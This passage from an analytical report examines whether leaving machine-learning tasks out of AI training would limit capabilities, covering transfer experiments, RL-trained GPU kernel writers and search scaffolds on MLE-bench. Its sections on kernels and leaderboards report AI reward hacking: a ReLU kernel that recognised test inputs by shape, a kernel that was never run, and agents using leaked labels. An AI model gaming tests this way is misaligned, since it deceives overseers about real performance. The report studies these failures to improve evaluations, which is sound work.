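| Move a robot-control model to another machine learning library and speed it up | Translating code and comparing outputs | Finding out where the GPU loses time |
| Rebuild a framework that tests numerical representations of text | Nearly all of the work | Very little |
| Fine-tune a small language model to follow instructions | Preparing files and running the training service | Choosing data and settings, judging a noisy score |
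| Write a fast GPU kernel for a protein-structure model | Checking that the output is correct | Using the chip's memory efficiently |
| Train a small language model that fits in 32 MB | Meeting the size limit | Choosing a design and dividing up limited training time |

An exclusion would therefore hardly affect the second task, but it might matter a good deal for the third and fifth. Even for those two, tasks outside machine learning can teach some of the missing skills. In two SWE-Marathon tasks, the agent must improve a score by repeated trials, in one by matching up protein networks and in the other by rearranging code for an invented chip. Practice at these would teach an agent to measure, change something and measure again, though the measurements are less noisy than in machine learning and usually need far fewer resources.

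A reasonable guess is that a leading developer's general training would recover more than MLExpert's coding demonstrations did, at least on short, well-specified tasks. The recovery share is probably lower for projects that depend on many expensive experiments, but none of the results above measure it there.

### An experiment to measure the effect

Applying the effect test to all machine learning tasks at once would measure transfer directly. Two copies of the same model would train on a large general collection of tasks. Copy A would also practise machine learning tasks, while copy B would use the same amount of computation to practise other tasks. Both would then attempt machine learning tasks that neither had seen. If the starting model scored 40%, copy A 65% and copy B 50%, the exclusion would withhold 15 points. General practice would have recovered 10 of the 25 points that copy A gained,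 a recovery share of 40%. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such comparison, even between office tasks and an equal amount of coding practice. Xi and colleagues' experiment is similar, but it used small models, trained them in one environment at a time and included no machine learning tasks.

Replacement tasks would be easy to find. Prime Intellect, which provides training infrastructure, offers about 365,000 ready-made tasks, including some 198,000 in software engineering and 28,600 at the command line. The choice of tasks would affect the result, given what Liu and colleagues found about Sokoban and household chores. A developer trying to get around the purpose of a rule would choose the tasks that transfer best, so the experiment should include one version of copy B with long, difficult tasks and one with a random selection.

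Researchers would also have to decide whether "the same computation" means equal computing time or an equal number of updates. With equal computing time, copy B could complete many more rollouts than copy A, because machine learning rollouts are so slow. That comparison would measure the practical effect of an exclusion, since a real developer could also use the saved computation. Giving both copies the same number of updates would isolate the effect of the subject matter.

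If the starting model's developer has already trained it on machine learning tasks, both copies begin with some of the skill, and the experiment will underestimate how much skill an exclusion withholds. A version saved before any agentic reinforcement learning would be a better starting point. The experimenters would then have to find and remove any hidden machine learning work in the general collection, such as fixing bugs in PyTorch, or copy B would practise the excluded skill as well.

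The test set should include long projects as well as Kaggle competitions. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* is one possible source. It has 34 tasks, each with a time limit of up to 20 hours. Some are in AI research and performance engineering, including one in which the agent trains a weather forecasting model. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so they can reflect partial progress. Only some of the tasks involve machine learning, so researchers would need more machine learning tasks from other sources to get a precise answer.

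The recovery share is hard to measure precisely because it combines three uncertain scores. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the gain from machine learning training is 20 points, a recovery share of 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Getting each score that precise could take about 600 independent attempts per model if the model succeeds about half the time. Researchers should also repeat the training, since two runs on identical tasks can produce somewhat different models.

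A leading developer could afford this experiment. Surge trained a trillion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, and the larger expense would probably be the machine learning rollouts and the long test projects. Running ordinary coding benchmarks on both copies would cost little more and would show whether leaving out machine learning tasks also makes an agent worse at other programming.

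## GPU kernel optimization as a training domain

Kernel optimization means rewriting a kernel so that it gives the same results in less time. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at this, and faster kernels let a developer do more training on the same chips. But the same skill is used to speed up weather simulations and video games, and much of it is general techniques for making programs faster, which a model can practise on code that doesn't involve neural networks.

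### Why kernels are slow and how to speed them up

A language model's calculations are long sequences of operations on arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices or replacing every negative number with zero. For each operation, the GPU runs a program called a kernel, in which thousands of threads do the same small calculation on different parts of the array. Each thread reads its numbers from the GPU's main memory, does the calculation, and writes the result back. A kernel can also use a small amount of much faster memory next to the processors as a workspace.

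A GPU kernel often takes longer to move data than to do arithmetic on it. Suppose a GPU can move 4 trillion bytes and do 60 trillion additions per second, and a kernel adds two arrays of a billion 4-byte numbers each. The kernel reads 8 GB and writes 4 GB, which takes 3 milliseconds. The additions take less than 0.02 milliseconds. Engineers call such a kernel memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

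Suppose the next operation replaces every negative sum with zero, a step called ReLU. A separate kernel would have to read the 4 GB of sums and write 4 GB of results, which adds 2 milliseconds. Fusing the two operations into one kernel reduces the total time from 5 milliseconds to 3, because the kernel sets negative sums to zero while they are still inside the processor and writes each result once. Storing each number in 2 bytes would cut the time to 1.5 milliseconds, but the results would be less precise.

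Multiplying large matrices is different because the calculation uses each number many times. For two matrices with N rows and N columns, each of the N² results depends on a whole row and a whole column, so a simple kernel reads about 2N³ numbers. A tiled kernel copies small square blocks into fast memory and uses them for many results before fetching more. With blocks 64 numbers wide, it reads about 1/64 as much from main memory. Arithmetic then usually limits the speed. Lower precision helps with that too, since recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits called Tensor Cores that multiply lower-precision matrices much faster.

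### Why the domain suits reinforcement learning

A GPU kernel task starts with a slow version of the code, whose outputs serve as the correct answers. The verifier runs this version and the agent's version on the same random inputs and compares their outputs and running times, so nobody has to write tests or label data. One run usually takes milliseconds, far less than training a model for a Kaggle competition.

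Developers can also produce the tasks automatically. *DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a program that links common PyTorch operations at random and then solves for array sizes that fit together. The program can generate 100,000 valid tasks in about an hour and a half on a 32-core machine.

Running the tasks is harder. Faulty kernels often crash the GPU, and a second program on the same chip distorts the timing measurements, so each attempt needs a GPU to itself.

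Researchers usually measure skill at kernel optimization on KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark with 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations that benefit from fusion, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Fast@1 is the share of kernels that are correct and at least as fast as the original PyTorch code, and Fast@1.2 requires them to be at least 1.2 times as fast. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because PyTorch's optional compiler, torch.compile, already fuses many of the operations that ordinary PyTorch runs one after another.

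### Dr. Kernel: three versions of each kernel

*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained open models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language that resembles Python. The models first learned from demonstrations of GPT-5 writing and revising kernels for 8,000 tasks, then went through reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per task.

In each rollout the model reads a PyTorch program and writes a kernel. A system called KernelGym runs the kernel in a separate process, so that a crash does not stop the training. It returns either an error message or the running time, along with a profile of how long each part took. The model uses this feedback to write a second version and then a third. Each version earns a reward:

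R = 0, if the results are wrong

R = 1 + min(old time / new time, 3) + p, if they are correct

Here p is the fraction of the GPU's running time spent in the model's own kernels. A correct program that runs 1.5 times as fast as the original, with p = 0.8, receives a reward of 3.3. The cap of 3 stops a rare timing error from producing a huge reward.

Liu and colleagues added p because the models had begun to optimize only trivial operations. A model would write a kernel for a simple sum and leave everything else to PyTorch, producing code that was correct and marginally faster. In one case the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time. In training without p, Fast@1 kept rising, but Fast@1.2 stopped improving after about 100 updates. The researchers also discarded all samples with p below 0.3 and some of those between 0.3 and 0.4.

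A version also gets credit for the versions that follow it, so the model learns to write first versions that it can improve. In one example, the trained model wrote three versions of a kernel for layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers, and reached speedups of 1.04, 1.21 and 1.45. Without p, the rewards would be 2.04, 2.21 and 2.45. The first version's credit would be the sum of all three, 6.70, and the second's would be the sum of the last two, 4.66.

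The last step compares each rollout's score with the average score of the others in its group. Ordinary GRPO includes the rollout itself in the average, which weakens the signal from a rare success. If one of four rollouts scores 4 and the others score 0, GRPO subtracts an average of 1 from the successful rollout's score, while Liu and colleagues subtract 0.

On Level 2, the 8B model's Fast@1.2 was 5.6% after the demonstrations and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. The 14B model reached 25.6%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (26.7%) and GPT-5 (28.6%), but only 1.2% on whole networks. Against torch.compile, the 14B model's Fast@1.2 on Level 2 was 1.9%, so it had mostly learned to make improvements that a compiler can already make.

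The demonstrations seem to have contributed little by themselves, since the standard Qwen3-8B model also scored 5.6%. In MLExpert, by contrast, demonstrations recovered about 70% of the total gain. Excluding these tasks only from reinforcement learning might therefore withhold more skill at kernel optimization than at Kaggle competitions, although the later training might not have worked without the demonstrations.

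### CUDA Agent: a larger model with a command line

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion weights, to write CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language. They built 6,000 tasks, mostly by having a language model join two PyTorch operations, such as a softmax followed by a convolution. They kept only tasks that ran in 1 to 100 milliseconds, gave repeatable results and did not closely resemble anything in KernelBench.

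The agent works much like a software engineer. It profiles the original program, writes a kernel, compiles it, tests it and revises it, for up to 150 turns. It also receives written instructions with a checklist of optimizations, which puts fusion and tiling first and lower precision near the end. The reward has four levels:

- −1 if the results are wrong
- 1 if they are right but the kernel is not at least 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
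- 2 if it is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch
- 3 if it is also more than 5% faster than torch.compile

Using the speedup itself as the reward worked much less well, because some operations are far easier to speed up than others. The model trained this way beat torch.compile on 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the model trained with the four reward levels.

The first attempt at training collapsed after 17 updates. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of CUDA code, which makes up less than 0.01% of pretraining data. The model assigned very low probabilities to much of the code it wrote, and small rounding errors in those probabilities made the updates erratic. So the researchers first trained the model to write kernels in a single attempt, then fine-tuned it on its own successful rollouts as an agent. They also trained a second network to predict a rollout's final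 score from its early steps. Agentic reinforcement learning then ran for 150 updates without collapsing.

The table gives results on all 250 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup is a geometric mean over correct kernels, so one kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it average to 1.

| Model | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
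| Seed1.6 before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| Seed1.6 after training | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

On complete networks, the share of tasks on which Seed1.6 beat torch.compile rose from 2% to 90%. These figures count the best kernel from each rollout, whereas Dr. Kernel's always count the third version, so the results are not comparable. Even so, the gain is much larger than any of the medal-rate gains from machine learning training, and there was more left for reinforcement learning to add after pretraining.

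Some of the solutions depend more on mathematics than on knowledge of GPUs. One KernelBench program builds a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is zero except on its diagonal and multiplies it by another matrix of the same size, which takes about 69 billion multiplications. The trained agent's kernel gets the same result by multiplying each row of the second matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which takes about 17 million multiplications and avoids building the first matrix.

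### What stricter tests did to the gains

Speed is easy to measure, but a program can fake it by replaying a stored answer, altering the timer, or moving its work to a part of the GPU that the timer does not cover. In Dr. Kernel's early training, one program defined a kernel to satisfy the verifier and never ran it. KernelGym counts such programs as wrong. Without that check, training stopped improving after about 50 updates. With it, the share of reward hacking fell from about 20% to 3%. On NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 14.5% of the kernels agents submitted. The most common fault was calculating at lower precision than the task required and converting the result back.

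*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploitable flaw in KernelBench's tests. The standard test inputs lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognised the test input by its shape and returned it untouched, with a recorded speedup of 374 times.

The researchers added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers. They also made the baseline fairer by turning on TF32, a setting that lets PyTorch use Tensor Cores at slightly lower precision. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from the fairer baseline, not from cheating that the hidden tests exposed. On Level 2, turning on TF32 lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

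GPT-5.5 was still skilled at fusion. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Level 2 test with 2-byte numbers, for which PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as the baseline. The model had to write each kernel without running it, so an agent that can test and revise its code should do better.

CUDA Agent's results may be partly inflated in the same way. Its solution to one Level 3 task enabled TF32, and if the baseline ran without it, part of the speedup came from a setting that any engineer could change.

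A kernel can also pass every test in isolation but fail inside a real system. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from changes that engineers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Five models from late 2025 and early 2026 attempted each task as agents. The researchers put the resulting kernels into the original software and checked whether a language model running on them kept its accuracy and speed.

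Of the 155 attempts, 67 passed all the unit tests, but only 29 also preserved accuracy and speed. In one failure, the new kernel added partial results in an unpredictable order and rounded them differently. The resulting errors were tiny, but they accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens until the language model got worse at school mathematics.

Kernels that passed the unit tests ran about as fast as the engineers' own versions, which were a strong baseline because experts had already reviewed and accepted them. The agents succeeded in 23% of attempts to speed up an existing kernel and 31% of attempts to modify one, but in only 5% of attempts to write a new one.

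Newer models have made this picture look dated. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., November 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5, working in a system that ran over a thousand agents at once, had written correct kernels for all 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench*. On the 209 problems in the public rankings the researchers entered, NVIDIA measured the kernels running 4.4 times as fast as an optimized PyTorch baseline. The agents saw no reference kernels. They found ways to cheat, which the researchers caught and blocked. In one case, the researchers replaced a kernel that had a speedup of 1.62 because it failed on extreme inputs, even though the replacement was slower than the baseline.

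### What faster kernels are worth

A faster matrix multiplication kernel is useful to almost anyone with a GPU. It makes chatbots cheaper to run, including those that hospitals run on their own machines. Climate models, molecular simulations and computer graphics benefit from the same techniques, and sometimes from the same kernel.

The saving also lets an AI developer do more training with the same hardware. In the November video for investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic defines its total effective compute as its physical capacity times the "compute multipliers" it discovers. With a multiplier of 4, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs 25, or the company can use all 100 to train a model that would have needed 400. Faster kernels also act as a multiplier, though usually a much smaller one.

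The gain depends on how much of the training time the kernel takes. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes 5% of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/1.23) = 1.009, or about 0.9%. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to adding roughly 900 chips.

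| Share of training time | Kernel speedup | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.009 |
| 5% | No limit | 1.053 |
| 90% | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.82 |

Even an infinitely fast version of the first kernel would add only about 5%. Large gains require improving most of the kernels in a training run, and leading developers have already optimized theirs heavily. The 4.4-fold speedup over PyTorch is therefore weak evidence of how much faster a frontier training run could become.

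Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula, these figures imply that the kernel took about 5.3% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says the system cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

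That saving in labour may matter more than the 1%. In the same investor video, Anthropic described a more dramatic case, in which Claude Mythos Preview ported Claude to AMD chips in three days. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) specifies that the work covered prompt processing for one model, the stage in which a model reads the user's text before it begins to answer. The three days therefore did not cover training.

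International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) points out that the development could make it cheaper to switch GPU suppliers. A developer that can quickly use any chip on the market can also get more chips. If that increased its computing capacity by 5%, the benefit would be about five times that of AlphaEvolve's kernel. But porting kernels is easier than writing them from scratch. Anthropic already ran Claude on three other families of chips, so Mythos had working kernels to translate, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that having them helps a great deal.

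### Whether an exclusion would bind

An agent can learn many of the skills of GPU kernel optimization from other programming tasks. Tiling also speeds up matrix multiplication on a CPU, because the CPU keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast cache. Compiler engineers fuse loops for the same reason that kernel engineers fuse operations. An agent that speeds up a fluid simulation has to profile the program, find the slowest part, move less data and check that the answer has not changed. A rule that excluded only code for training or running models would still let agents practice all of these tasks.

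Agents may not learn the details of GPU languages this way. In RealisticTritonBench, about 65% of unit test failures came from breaking Triton's rules. For example, one model called a function that finds the smallest number in an array when it needed the smaller of two numbers. Documentation explains these rules, but the agents made such mistakes even with a command line and the surrounding code. Practice with a compiler that rejects bad code probably teaches the rules more reliably.

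Nobody appears to have published a direct test of transfer between kernel optimization and other performance work, in either direction. Liu et al. and Dai et al. tested their trained models only on kernels. One comparison in the Dr. Kernel results is weak evidence that an exclusion could work. Qwen3-Coder, a 30B model specialised for programming, had a Fast@1.2 of 5.0% on Level 2, while the general-purpose Qwen3-32B had 9.4%, so extra training on ordinary code gave no visible advantage. The comparison is rough, because the coding model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token.

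A proper test would take fairly little compute, since kernel rollouts are short. One copy of a model would train on kernels and another on compilers and numerical code for CPUs. Researchers would test both copies on both kinds of work, with hidden inputs and a fair baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5's results cannot settle the question because Anthropic may already have trained the model on kernels, even though Qu and colleagues did not train it further. The agents could read NVIDIA's code library and a public wiki, but requiring them to use reference material that was otherwise optional did not measurably improve their results. The model evidently knew most of what it needed, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that knowledge came from pretraining.

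Anyone who holds a model's weights could also restore the skill. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a general coding model with 7 billion parameters on 2,026 short examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on their randomly generated programs. With a search that splits long programs into smaller kernels, the model beat ordinary PyTorch on 92% of Level 2 tasks, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2. Training on random programs was enough to prepare it for realistic ones.

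The effect of the rule would depend heavily on its wording. If it excluded only kernels for neural networks, a developer could teach nearly the same skill with matrix multiplications from physics and engineering. Excluding all GPU performance work would prevent this, but it would also rule out work for science and graphics, and the developer could still train the model on compilers and code for ordinary processors. A narrow rule would probably do little to limit a frontier model's skill, while a broad one might noticeably weaken its first attempts on new chips, for which there is little public code to learn from.

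Software other than kernels can also save computing power. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This percentage is nearly as large as the saving on Gemini's training, and it applies to far more machines. An inspector who judged tasks by subject would classify job scheduling as ordinary software and leave it in the training collection.

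## Search at run time without further training

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel by testing many versions of it, without changing the weights of the Gemini models that wrote them. Scaffolds for machine learning engineering search in much the same way. An exclusion rule doesn't restrict these scaffolds, so a developer could leave every machine learning task out of training and still give the finished model a good scaffold and a day on a GPU for each problem.

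### How AIDE searches

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine learning engineering as a search through possible programs. Their scaffold, AIDE, keeps every program the model has written in a tree. Each program is a single Python file with a validation score, and a link connects it to the program it revised. In each round, AIDE applies a fixed rule:

- If the tree has too few first drafts, the model writes a short plan and a complete new program.
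- If a program has crashed and still has debugging attempts left, the model receives the code and the error log and tries to repair it.
- Otherwise, the model usually receives the best working program and makes one change to it, such as switching the optimizer.

AIDE runs the new program, adds it to the tree with its score, and starts the next round. When the budget runs out, AIDE submits the program with the highest validation score.

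Suppose the task is to identify leaves in photographs and AIDE starts with three drafts. Two score 0.84 and 0.88. The third crashes, and scores 0.86 after the model repairs it. AIDE then returns to the 0.88 program. Adding rotated copies of the photographs raises its score to 0.90, but lowering the learning rate then reduces it to 0.89, so the next revision starts from the 0.90 program. The model makes one change at a time, so the effect of each change on the score is clear.

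The model's prompt contains only the program to revise, a summary of earlier ideas and their scores, and basic facts about the dataset, so it stays short however long the search lasts. In ReAct, by contrast, the record of a rollout keeps growing. When Zhou and colleagues raised the step limit for one of their trained 30B models in ReAct, its medal rate rose until the limit reached 30 steps and then fell. The scaffold had to delete old messages, and the model often got stuck repeating itself.

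In early tests on MLE-bench, GPT-4o's performance depended heavily on its scaffold. It won medals in 0.8% of the 75 competitions with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reported a best result of 16.9%, from OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Search helps partly because the agent gets many chances. By the pass@k formula, a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts.

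Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail at the same tasks for the same reasons. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at half the tasks in a benchmark and never succeeds at the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but with 40 attempts at each task it would solve only about 49% of the tasks.

The number of attempts can still make a large difference. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran MLEvolve, a more recent tree-search scaffold, on ten competitions with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. At the highest reasoning setting, the model thought for so long that MLEvolve tried only about 19 programs in 24 hours. At a medium setting, it tried about 63, and the medal rate rose from 0% to 25%, while the share of programs that failed hardly changed.

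### Choosing by validation score

Repeated attempts are only useful if the agent can tell which one succeeded. On a Kaggle task it usually can, because it gives each program a validation score, such as accuracy on labelled data set aside before training, whereas an agent writing an essay has no comparable check.

But the score is noisy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours programs that scored well by luck. If an agent writes 40 programs that all have a true accuracy of 91%, and tests them on 1,000 photographs with independent errors, the best will score about 93% on average. The two extra points disappear on the test set. If one of the 40 is truly half a point more accurate, another will often still score higher by chance. AIDE also builds new programs from the one with the highest score so far, so a long search can gradually overfit the validation photographs.

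Brilliantov and colleagues measured the loss on 29 competitions with GLM 5.2, an open model. They compared the submission with the best validation score to the one with the best hidden test score, which an agent could not identify. After 24 hours of independent attempts, the submission with the best validation score beat 64% of human entries on average, while the one with the best test score would have beaten 71%. When the model instead worked on each competition in one continuous session, the loss was less than 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 for independent attempts.

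A likely reason is that each independent attempt splits the data in its own way, so the scores are not comparable. In a 12-hour version of the experiment, Brilliantov and colleagues gave all the attempts a shared starting program and validation method. The loss fell from 5.4 points to 2.0, but the best programs also got worse, and the submissions the agent chose did no better than before.

Search also loses medals when it chooses the wrong program to submit. On 30 competitions, MLEvolve with GLM 5.2 produced a medal-winning program in 50% of runs but submitted one in only 39%. Pass@k measures the chance of producing at least one success in k attempts, so it can considerably overstate how often search submits a successful program.

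### Operators and search policies

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied which parts of such a scaffold matter. They call the ways of changing a program operators. AIDE's operators are drafting, debugging and improving, each with its own instructions to the model. The search policy determines which program to change next. The researchers varied both, in scaffolds they named AIRA, and compared three policies:

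- A greedy policy extends the best program so far, as AIDE does.
- Monte Carlo tree search also explores branches that it has rarely visited, in case a weak start leads to something better.
- An evolutionary policy keeps a population of programs and derives new ones from the better members.

Toledo and colleagues found that high performance depended on how the operators and the policy interacted. The best pairing raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%, or about two more medals in 22 competitions.

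Brilliantov and colleagues compared policies again with GLM 5.2. One of theirs gives each program a priority:

priority = rank + 0.75 × √(ln(N + 1) / (m + 1))

Here N is the number of programs in the tree and m is the number of revisions the model has made directly to this one. The rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and a program gets credit for the best score among its descendants. In a tree of 20 programs, the top-ranked program has a priority of 1.44 if the model has revised it eight times. A program ranked in the middle with no revisions has a priority of 1.81, so the model revises that one next.

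Over 24 hours, this policy did about as well as making independent attempts, always revising the latest program, or searching greedily. The largest difference in the share of human entries beaten was 2.7 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, a simple greedy agent also nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to work better when many changes led to improvement, and broader search when improvements were rare.

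### Later scaffolds and the MLE-bench standings

More recent scaffolds add planning, memory and teams of agents. The original ML-Master used a rule-based tree search. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes its successor, ML-Master 2.0, which retrieves lessons from earlier tasks and has the model write a research plan with several directions and concrete suggestions for each. The agent tries the suggestions in parallel, condenses what it learned into notes, and writes the next plan.

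In Matryoshka Agent, built by some of the developers of MLE-Dojo, an orchestrator model with specialised tools coordinates other language models that write and rewrite the code, according to *BuggyMLE* (2026). Brilliantov and colleagues also list Matryoshka among the systems that train the underlying model, so its results would not isolate the effect of search.

The table shows selected entries from the official leaderboard on the benchmark's project page, *mle bench*, as of April 2026. The medal rates are for all 75 competitions.

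| Scaffold | Model | Hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 8.6% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| AIRA | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 61.3% |
| Disarray | Four models from three companies | 24 | 77.8% |

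Disarray's developers acknowledged that the agent used leaked test labels, so its score is not a fair record. Several competitions have such leaks. In the competition about requests for free pizza, for example, a data field can name the user who gave the pizza, which reveals that the request succeeded.

Higher scores have appeared since. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that a system called Iris scored 64.9% in 12 hours. The most recent result is from November, when *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reported that a scaffold named MLEvolver (not the earlier MLEvolve) won medals in 16 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions. AIDE won medals in 13 in the same tests.

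Much of the rise since 2024 probably comes from better models. Switching from AIDE to R&D-Agent raised o1-preview's medal rate by about 5 points, whereas switching R&D-Agent from o1-preview to GPT-5 raised it by 13 points, even though the GPT-5 runs had half the time. AIDE's 13 medals cover 59% of the Lite competitions, up from 36% with o1-preview. Memorization may also contribute to these scores. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* warns that the models' training sets probably include data from old competitions, and introduces a benchmark of 25 competitions that were still running.

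### Models that run their own search

AIDE dates from a time when a model could only write code and wait for the scaffold to run it. Current models can inspect data, run programs and correct errors themselves. Brilliantov and colleagues tested whether such a model still needs an elaborate scaffold. Their scaffold, Malena, starts a single 24-hour session in which the model decides what to try. If the model stops early, the scaffold reports the remaining time and prompts it to continue. The model also has a few simple tools for registering submissions, checking the hardware and running jobs in the background.

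The table gives medal rates on 30 competitions, most of medium difficulty. Every run had the same GPU and time limit. Arbor maintains a tree of research ideas, and AiScientist keeps its notes in log files.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% |
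| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not tested | 20.0% | 22.2% |

None of the published scaffolds was significantly better than Malena with the three stronger models. With Gemma, the weakest model, MLEvolve's programs beat 43% of human entries, compared with 32% for Malena's. The researchers may have understood their own scaffold best, although they fixed faults in the others and tried alternative settings.

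Malena still relies on search, but the model directs it. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 typically built one general pipeline and spent the rest of the session changing parts of it, reusing their data-loading code and partly trained models. Toward the end they concentrated on combining several models' predictions. Brilliantov and colleagues think training as a coding agent now does what hand-built scaffolds used to do. Since an exclusion rule permits that training, a model could learn to search without practising on any machine learning task.

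That conclusion is uncertain, because the developers of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 may have used machine learning tasks in training. Du and colleagues deliberately taught MLExpert to make these long-run decisions. If excluding machine learning tasks left a model worse at managing its own experiments, the model might behave more like Gemma, and a scaffold with a fixed search rule could partly compensate.

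### Search compared with training

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with SandMLE, the untrained 14B model had a higher medal rate in AIDE (27.3%) than the trained version had in ReAct (22.7%). The results for the 30B model were the opposite, as it gained nothing from AIDE while training doubled its medal rate in ReAct. The difference for the 14B model is a single medal, but the same pattern is clearer in the MLE-Dojo scores.

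| Untrained model and change | HumanRank before | HumanRank after |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, with SandMLE training | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| 14B, with AIDE | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| 30B, with SandMLE training | 29.1 | 38.6 |
| 30B, with AIDE | 29.1 | 26.0 |

AIDE improved the 14B model's score nearly ten times as much as training did, but made the 30B model slightly worse. Much of this difference may be due to how often each model made a valid submission. In MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, the 14B model produced valid predictions for only 27% of the tasks, and AIDE raised that to 74%. For the 30B model, AIDE lowered the share from 71% to 60%. A scaffold that keeps debugging until something works helps most when the model often submits nothing usable. On MLE-bench Lite, however, the 30B model also made more valid submissions with AIDE, 21 instead of 15, but won no more medals.

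GLM 5.2's results indicate roughly how much search can add to a much stronger model. It won medals in 37% of the 29 competitions in a single attempt of up to six hours, with one full run of its program, and in 59% in a 24-hour Malena session. This gain of 22 or 23 points from search is near the top of the range for machine learning training, which on Lite added about 5 points to the 14B SandMLE model in ReAct and about 26 to MLExpert. The comparison is rough because the models and competitions differ.

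Search and training can also add to each other. MLExpert and its starting model both had hours to improve their programs, yet practice on machine learning tasks still made that much difference. Yu and colleagues found that their diagnostic tools helped little without training. Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate fell from 65.2% to 61.2% when it had the tools, and the untrained 35B Qwen model's rose only from 34.4% to 35.6%. After training, the Qwen model succeeded in 69.2% of runs with the tools and 51.2% without them.

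### Slow tasks and tasks without a score

Repeated attempts at a Kaggle task are cheap for a company. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that 24 hours on one A100 GPU costs $24 to $85, and a median Malena run used about $12 worth of GLM 5.2. Forty such runs, including GPU time, would cost roughly $1,400 to $3,900. Results improved quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten.

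Repeated attempts are much more expensive when each experiment occupies 1,000 GPUs for a week. At the same hourly prices, one attempt costs about $170,000 to $600,000. Forty would cost $7 million to $24 million and take 40 weeks unless the company had more GPUs to spare. A trained agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, while an agent that succeeds 5% of the time needs 68 attempts for the same chance.

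Tests that use less compute reduce the problem. *ArchPilot* describes a scaffold that evaluates candidates with proxies before starting full training runs. A proxy might be a smaller model or a shorter run. This works if the candidates rank in the same order at full size, which is hard to guarantee when some faults appear only on thousands of chips.

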